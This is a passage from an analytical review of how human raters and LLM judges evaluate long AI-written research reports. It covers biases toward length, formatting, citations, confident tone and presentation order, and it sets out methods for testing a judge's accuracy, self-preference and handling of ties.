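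One countermeasure is to compare only texts of similar length. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) did this with fact-checking articles, choosing sets that averaged 351 words for human writers and 334 for language models. This removes the visible difference in length, but the study didn't test whether it made people's choices better. With research reports, matching would also exclude pairs in which one system covers more because it writes more. Asking both systems for the same length would avoid that problem, but the comparison would no longer test how well each system judges the length a query needs.

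### Why subtracting length can remove real coverage

Statistical adjustment leaves the texts alone and changes the ranking instead. The best-known version is from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which describes a change to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. With strengths on a logarithmic scale, the model is:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in length)

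Here γ measures how strongly votes depend on length. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. It adds similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. It then ranks the models by strength alone, which estimates how they would do if every pair of answers had the same length and formatting.

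This moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) uses the same method to adjust for how long an answer takes to load.

The adjusted ranking is fairer if the preference for length is a bias, but it can be badly wrong if longer answers are better. Suppose raters have no length bias and care only about how many of the user's questions a report answers, and each extra question answered multiplies a report's odds of winning by 1.65. Suppose also that each one takes another 1,200 words, as in the bus reports. A system that usually answers two more questions than its rival will win 73% of comparisons. But the model has a term for length and none for coverage, so it attributes the whole advantage to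 length and puts the adjusted win rate at 50%, even though raters preferred the system for its coverage.

Now suppose the raters ignore coverage and reward every extra 1,200 words by the same amount. The votes would be identical, and so would the adjusted win rate of 50%, which would now be correct. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which situation is real. Researchers need a separate measure of coverage, and some reports that are long but cover little, or short but cover a lot.

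There is little evidence that adjustment makes a ranking more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' abilities without using votes. The correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The small drop from adjusting for formatting could easily be due to chance. The index also doesn't measure how well an answer serves its reader, so a higher correlation with it doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking.

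*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what an automated judge would have preferred if the answers had been equal in length. This raised the judge's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The result can't show whether those people were biased towards longer answers, because their votes were the standard.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together, which seems right because readers can then see which models' positions depend on how one interprets length and style. In their data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

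### Formatting

In the Compar:IA votes, bold text was more strongly linked to winning than any other formatting feature. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had about a 54% chance of winning, up from 50%, after accounting for other formatting and for which model wrote the answer. After also accounting for length and language, the figure was about 53%. Headings had a smaller effect, and the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from chance.

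The effects of formatting and length are hard to separate because longer answers usually have more formatting. In Chatbot Arena, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS included length in the statistical model. A rater who prefers formatting may also be judging usefulness, since headings help readers find the part they need in a 4,000-word report.

Bold text was much less strongly linked to winning in longer conversations. It raised the chance of winning to about 57% when people voted after one exchange, but to only 52% when they voted after several. People who spend longer with a chatbot may pay less attention to its formatting. But users decided whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

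Putting both reports into the same plain template before anyone rates them could reduce the influence of presentation, but none of these studies tested this. A template would also hide real differences in layout, so raters would need to score layout separately if it matters to the project. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from merit will take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

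### Number of citations

In *Search Arena*, a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations raised a response's chance of winning to about 55%. Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 for the number of irrelevant citations and 0.29 for the number of supporting ones.

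This is more worrying than the result for length, because an irrelevant citation has no obvious value to the reader. But it is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other strengths.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long, and the researchers attached zero, one or five citations to each. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

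Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance, so having any citation seemed to matter more than the number. Random links raised trust about a third as much as valid ones. The effects are small, and a trust rating for a three-sentence answer may not predict how someone would choose between two reports with dozens of citations each.

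Checking the links might remove the advantage of bad citations. When participants looked at the address behind a random link, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. But they checked links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and those who did may already have been suspicious. To find out whether checking helps, researchers would have to assign some raters at random to do it. With 75 citations per report, having someone else check a sample and give the rater the results would probably be more practical.

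### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write cautiously or assertively in tasks such as summarising news articles and answering how-to questions. Crowd workers marked the outputs with factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked some of them.

| Tone | Outputs in which crowd workers saw factual errors | Outputs in which the researchers saw them |
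|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each tone, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for assertive outputs is too large to be chance. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

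Crowd workers missed most of the errors, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Telling raters to check facts therefore does little good if they don't have time to do it.

Hosking and colleagues found that people who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score let those errors affect the score more. This is some evidence for asking raters to list faults first, but listing faults can't help with errors they don't notice. The researchers didn't test any way of making assertively stated errors easier to spot. Rewriting both reports in a neutral tone would remove the assertiveness, but it would also remove useful information, since a good report's confidence should match the strength of its evidence.

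### Order of presentation

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people rated pairs of responses that they either read or heard. They rated the second response an estimated 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. When people who read the responses picked a winner, their two ratings differed by 42 points on average. An order effect this size would therefore rarely reverse a clear preference, but it could decide a close comparison.

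In the Compar:IA votes, the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time, so voters as a group didn't favour either position. Visitors to that website see both answers at once and can look back and forth. Raters of long reports have to read one and then the other, so order may affect them more, but none of these studies tested that.

Shuffling the order of the reports keeps this bias from favouring one system, as it does with LLM judges, but it doesn't correct any single label. When two raters score each pair, researchers can do better by showing them the reports in opposite orders. A shared preference for whichever report comes second then makes the raters disagree more often, which gives researchers a chance of noticing it. The same preference would make them agree more often if they both read the reports in the same order.

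### Unfamiliarity with the subject

A rater who knows little about a subject can't easily tell that a figure is wrong or that an important topic is missing. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare paragraph-length answers and explain their choices. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by the non-expert raters of *WebGPT*. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the non-experts in 20. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the non-experts'. The non-experts more often based their choices on how concise or specific an answer was.

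These differences fit the idea that people judge answers by the qualities they are able to assess. But the two groups saw different questions and answers, and the experts wrote explanations about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. The study also doesn't show how often either group was right.

Hiring experts does not fully solve these problems. The experts in this study often disagreed with one another, with kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 in the four fields where the researchers could measure agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the experts valued, not to mistakes. Length can also sway experts. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, yet lengthening the weaker document changed many of their choices.

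Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested a different remedy, which was to score accuracy separately from other qualities. They first collected judgements of deliberately flawed answers from crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately improved the language models' evaluations but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. One likely reason is that a separate score doesn't help someone who can't recognise the error.

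### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Raters who all favour the same irrelevant feature can agree often and still do no better than chance. Suppose the longer report is better in half of the pairs, but raters choose the longer one 83% of the time regardless of quality. Two raters will then agree on about 72% of pairs, close to the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found among trained experts, yet their labels will be right only half the time. Using the majority vote of three raters makes the labels more consistent but no more accurate, because the majority will choose the longer report 92% of the time regardless of quality.

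Lv and colleagues' raters may have been unbiased, but their agreement rate can't establish that. The same is true of *Search Arena*. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the same pairs to check that visitors weren't voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the visitors 68% of the time. This is good evidence that the votes weren't random, but the experts may have been drawn to long answers with many citations too.

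In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time. The document written from the better prompt was nearly always the longer one, so the lawyers could have agreed because they shared a preference for length or because they recognized quality. The researchers could distinguish these explanations only when they reversed the lengths, making the document from the better prompt the shorter one.

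Projects can check for shared bias by adding a few test pairs whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One report in a pair could be a copy of the other with a thousand words of repetition added, or with irrelevant links attached to its claims. If raters prefer the altered copy more than half the time, the added feature is swaying them, however well they agree. Test pairs that researchers label by discussion, like the ones Lv and colleagues used, don't work as well for this because the researchers may share the raters' bias. None of the studies described here tried altered copies with full-length research reports.

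## Language models as raters under the same instructions

Human raters often have 15 minutes to compare two reports that take much longer to read properly. A language model can read both in full and judge thousands of pairs. Many developers therefore give a model the instructions they wrote for people and use it for most comparisons. In some studies, the model's verdicts match a human rater's about as often as two human raters' verdicts match each other. In others, they match little more often than would be expected by chance.

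### The judge behind the 69.1% win rate

Han and colleagues tried three of Google's own models as judges, using a prompt close to their instructions for human raters. They tested each model on about 200 pairs of reports that people had already labelled. Each pair had one report from Google's system and one from OpenAI's.

| Judge | Accuracy against human labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8% | 0.22 |
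| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.1% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 47.8% | 0.12 |
| A second human rater | 69.0% | not given |

The rater chosen was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models. Its ratings gave the main result, that Google's system beat OpenAI's on 69.1% of 205 queries.

A judge this noisy is unlikely to prefer Google's reports 69.1% of the time. To estimate its limit, we assume that one report in each pair really is better, that the labels record only the winner, and that people and the judge make independent errors, which favour either system equally often. People who agree with each other 69.0% of the time are then each right about 81% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them 60.8% of the time is right about 67.5% of the time. This judge would pick Google's report only about 67.5% of the time even if it were better on every query. To reach 69.1%, Google's report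 would have to be better on 104.5% of queries, which is impossible. If the human labels are always right, the judge is right only 60.8% of the time and the required share rises to 138%.

Chance could explain part of this, because with 200 pairs the 60.8% has a margin of error of about seven points. At the top of that range, the true win rate would be about 83%, which is possible but would be a much larger lead than Han and colleagues report.

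The calculation also doesn't apply if the 60.8% counts exact matches on all seven labels of the Google scale. With two equally common labels, 60.8% agreement would mean a correlation of 0.22, which matches the figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't fit, because its agreement is below 50%, which would mean a slightly negative correlation. Ties, a judge that favours one system, or a correlation based on the full scale could explain the mismatch.

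If the labels were two-way, the judge may have been more accurate on the 205 queries than on the test pairs. Its accuracy clearly varies. If it were always 67.5% accurate and its errors favoured neither system, it could not give any system a win rate below 32.5%, yet the four other systems that Han and colleagues compared with OpenAI's won only 2.6% to 21.8% of the time. If the test pairs came from an earlier version of Google's system that was closer to OpenAI's in quality, the final version's wins may have been easier to recognise.

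The judge may instead favour Google's reports. Suppose the two systems were equally good, and the judge was right 87% of the time when Google's report was better but only 48% when OpenAI's was. It would still match the human labels 60.8% of the time and give Google's system a win rate of 69.1%.

The judge may favour Google's reports for two reasons. First, the judge and the model that wrote the reports both belong to the Gemini family, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that judges favour their own output, perhaps because the text is familiar to them. Second, Google's system revises its drafts using a model's scores for helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two qualities that the final judge assesses. Adding the process that includes this self-scoring raised the win rate from 39.4% to 60.9%. Some of that gain may come from better reports and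 some from reports that suit the judge, but the win rate doesn't show how much comes from each.

### Newer judges and the ties they miss

Newer models have done better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and 50 people with computer science or AI training compared ten pairs of reports that AI systems had written about their own research projects. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual members of this expert group 68% of the time. This was more often than the experts agreed with each other, as expected of a good judge if the raters' errors are independent. It also agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Because there were so few pairs, the plausible range for the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%.

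*AISE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about academic research, tested three models as judges on 173 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair were similar in length, so a judge couldn't do well just by choosing the longer one. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.81 between its scores and human preferences.

Wu and colleagues report the highest agreement on full research reports. GPT-5.5, working within their system of separate criteria, matched 69 of 80 human preferences (86%, with a plausible range of 78% to 94%). It matched 69 of the 73 pairs where the reviewer picked a winner, but none of the seven that the reviewer called ties.

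The 86% doesn't prove that the judge is better than people, who agree about 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose pairs with small, medium and large gaps in the machine's own scores, so some were probably easy. All the labels also came from a single reviewer. A second reviewer might have matched the first on 90% of these pairs, which is more than the judge did, or on only 70%.

Other model judges also miss ties. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of paragraph-length answers and gave each judge a reference answer. The instructions allowed ties, but the best of seven models identified only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. New human annotators matched the original labels 79.9% of the time on average, while GPT-5 matched them 62.5% of the time. Most of the judges were older models, and having a reference answer made their task easier than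 judging a research report without one.

Agreement between judges also depends on how researchers count ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, pairs of models gave the same label 66% to 76% of the time when a tie counted as a label. Excluding every comparison that either model called a tie raised agreement to between 82% and 91%. A judge that never declares ties can therefore show high agreement when ties are excluded, even though its labels don't show how often the choice between two systems makes no difference.

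### Ranking systems and judging single pairs

A judge that is unreliable on single pairs can still rank systems correctly. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark in which a model scores each report for relevance, coverage and two aspects of citation quality. They compared the average scores with their experts' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for individual reports.

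The correlation of 0.40 is weaker evidence than it looks, because six systems form only 15 pairs and two unrelated rankings of six systems would match at least this well about one time in seven. It also depends heavily on Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the model ranked second. Leaving Elicit out raised the correlation to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that putting all the reports into one format made Elicit's less appealing to the experts, which would mean that formatting caused part of the disagreement.

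On individual pairs, the model's scores gave the same result as an expert 51.6% of the time, close to the 55.0% agreement between experts. But the average hides a large difference between easy and hard pairs:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Model and expert agree |
|---|---|---|
| The two most different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The model was better than a second expert at telling a strong system from a weak one. It was worse at telling two strong systems apart, which a developer needs to do when testing a small change to a system.

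A model judge's choice of winner can be less reliable when its scores for the two answers are close. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how well AI systems restore scientific context from memory, compared a Gemini judge with people who didn't know which system had produced which answer. When the judge's scores were less than two points apart, it picked the same winner as the person in 11 of 22 cases. They agreed in 9 of 10 cases when the gap was two to four points, and in all 29 when it was larger.

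Averaging over many queries doesn't help if a judge consistently rewards different qualities from the people it replaces. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave models the same head-to-head task as clinical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. The average correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a panel of models.

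The models' ratings in that study also differed more between systems than the specialists' ratings did. Random errors would have made the differences smaller. One explanation is that each model applied a single standard while the specialists' standards varied, so the specialists' votes partly cancelled out. A larger lead in an LLM judge's ratings therefore doesn't show that the judge is more accurate.

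Agreement may also depend on who supplies the labels. In a smaller part of their study, Hwang and colleagues compared the model with two groups of experts. The model agreed on 65.0% of 60 pairs with experts judging questions near their own field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs with experts judging questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues conclude that models can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. This is plausible, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance, and the two groups judged different questions and a slightly different set of systems.

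A follow-up test gives their view some support. The experts reviewed 151 disagreements with the model about whether a passage was relevant, and could often read the model's reasons. Both the specialists and the near-experts insisted on their original answer only 15–17% of the time. The near-experts more often switched to the model's answer, while the specialists more often called the question a matter of opinion. The near-experts may have learned something from the model or been less able to resist a confident explanation.

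### Comparing reports and scoring them one at a time

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to ask for one score. *LiveResearchBench* tried this, with a written description of what each score meant, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The models tended to give a favorable overall judgment and justify it in general terms, without looking for faults sentence by sentence.

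The developers then gave the judges narrower tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions, listing contradictions or comparing two reports for depth of analysis. They report agreement of 82% to 100%, but these tests made agreement easier to reach. A person checked 128 contradictions the judges had found and accepted 82% of them, which doesn't show how many the judges missed. For the yes-or-no questions, a person answered first, then read the judges' reasons and said whose verdict they preferred. A preference for either of the two final judges counted as agreement. Narrower tasks probably help, but these figures don't show by how much.

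In a more direct test, Wu and colleagues took 40 reports and had an AI model produce three new versions of each, one better, one worse and one equally good. People planned the changes and checked the results. The researchers then tested their full method, which uses both comparisons and individual scores, against a variant that applied the same criteria to one report at a time. The test covered 119 of the 120 new versions because one equally good version lacked a score from another method in the test.

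| Change to the report | Full method correct | One at a time correct |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Made worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |

The full method achieved an overall macro-F1 of 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for individual scoring. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's cut-off for a tie to get the best result on these same reports.

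Most of the advantage came from readability. Wu and colleagues checked whether each method noticed a change in the quality that the edit had targeted. For readability, the full method was right on 21 of 25 judgements and individual scoring on 6. For all the other qualities together, the full method was right on 49 of 98 and individual scoring on 44, although individual scoring was ahead by one on evidence. Comparison therefore seems to help an LLM judge mainly with qualities that have no obvious absolute standard, which is also the usual argument for having people compare reports.

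The full method missed more than half of the reports that had become worse. This is worrying for a developer who wants a warning when an update makes reports worse. The edits also kept the factual material and changed mainly the analysis, wording and presentation, so the test did not cover damage to the facts, which is important too.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Researchers can measure a judge's consistency without any human labels, so papers often report it. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the reports, GPT-5.5 chose the opposite winner in 6.49% of cases and switched between a winner and a tie in another 2.40%. They also compared three judges on 20 of the queries:

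| Judge | Same result in both orders | Opposite winner | Preference cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 6.3% | 0.18% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 86.1% | 13.0% | 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 15.3% | 1.18% |

Gemini's errors included position bias. In a smaller pilot, it reversed its verdict on readability 20 times, each time choosing whichever report came first. But order effects didn't determine the final ranking. DeepSeek reversed its verdicts nearly as often as Gemini, yet ranked the four systems in the same order as GPT-5.5, while Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with GPT-5.5's.

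A judge with low rates of reversals and cycles isn't choosing at random, but it can still be wrong. A rule that always picks the longer answer has no position bias and never produces a cycle, but in Fan and colleagues' test it matched the human labels only 47.7% of the time. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

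Repeatability can also depend on technical settings. Fan and colleagues reran their judges with randomness turned off, a common way to make results reproducible. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 59.6% to 2.7% in English. Guessing among three labels would score far higher, so the model was probably failing to return a usable verdict. Checking some raw outputs before trusting any summary can help developers catch this kind of failure.

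### Checking a judge before using it

A developer can start by having the judge compare every pair twice, with the reports in opposite orders. If the winner changes, the developer can record a tie or pass the pair to a person. *LiveResearchBench* instead averages the scores from the two orders. Both methods counter position bias and identify pairs on which the judge's verdict is unstable. Neither can detect a preference that doesn't depend on order, such as one for longer reports, confident language or the style of the judge's own model family.

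Detecting those preferences requires human labels. Two people should independently label pairs from the same systems and kinds of queries that the judge will be used on, without knowing its verdicts. The developer then uses some of these pairs to choose a model and prompt, and measures the judge's accuracy on the rest. Using the same pairs for both tends to overstate the chosen judge's accuracy. If three judges each had a true agreement rate with people of 55% and made unrelated errors, the highest of their scores on 200 pairs would average about 58%. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), for example, gave eight finance experts and three models the same guidance, and picked GPT-5 as its judge after a small test on reports about eight companies. Such a test can identify a bad judge, but new labels would give a fairer estimate of how good the chosen one is.

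Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors favor one system, so the developer should also compare the win rates from the judge and from human raters on the same pairs. A neutral judge that is noisier than people should produce a smaller lead than they do. With the accuracies estimated for the Google study, if people preferred Google's reports 62% of the time, a neutral judge would prefer them about 57% of the time. A figure near 69% on those pairs would be strong evidence that the judge favors Google's reports. The comparison can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the human raters, so padded copies and other altered reports are useful for testing judges as well as people.

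If the judge gives numerical scores, the developer must decide how close two scores have to be to count as a tie. Hwang and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the model the same share of ties as the experts. The judge then declares about the right number of ties, but not necessarily on the right pairs. If people and the judge each called 20% of pairs ties independently, they would both call a tie on only 4%. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* tried five thresholds and got the best agreement, 77%, by treating gaps of up to about one point as ties. Wu and colleagues also used one point, on a 100-point scale, and recovered no ties. A threshold needs testing on pairs that were not used to choose it, and even a good one can't distinguish two equally good reports from two reports whose differences the judge missed.

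Checking each quality separately shows where a judge goes wrong. When Hwang and colleagues had researchers and a model assess the same 80 claims, the two agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher didn't. An overall agreement rate would not have shown that the model was more lenient than the researchers about citations. A developer who knows this can tighten the instructions or have a person spot-check the claims the model accepts.

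These checks on single qualities can also show that a judge picks the right winner for doubtful reasons. Wu and colleagues' system agreed with the reviewer less often on every quality than on the overall choice. Among the qualities, agreement was highest on reasoning, at only 79%. Ties may explain part of the gap, since the reviewer could also give them for each quality. Still, a developer should trust the system's choice of winner more than its account of why that report won. The checks can't show whether the judge weighs the qualities against each other as readers would.

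Adding more judges is a less dependable safeguard. When Hwang and colleagues reran their benchmark with several models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, but their agreement with the experts was only 51% to 57%. If most of the judges make the same mistake, they will outvote a judge that is correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with human raters more closely than one large model did. A panel is therefore worth testing, but the test requires the same human labels as a test of a single judge.

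Human time is probably best spent on the pairs where the judge's scores are close. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, the judge and people disagreed about the winner only in pairs with score gaps below four points. Only 29 pairs had gaps of four points or more, though, so the judge's error rate on such pairs could still be as high as about one in ten. A developer who relies on such a cut-off should therefore also have people check a random sample of the pairs above it.
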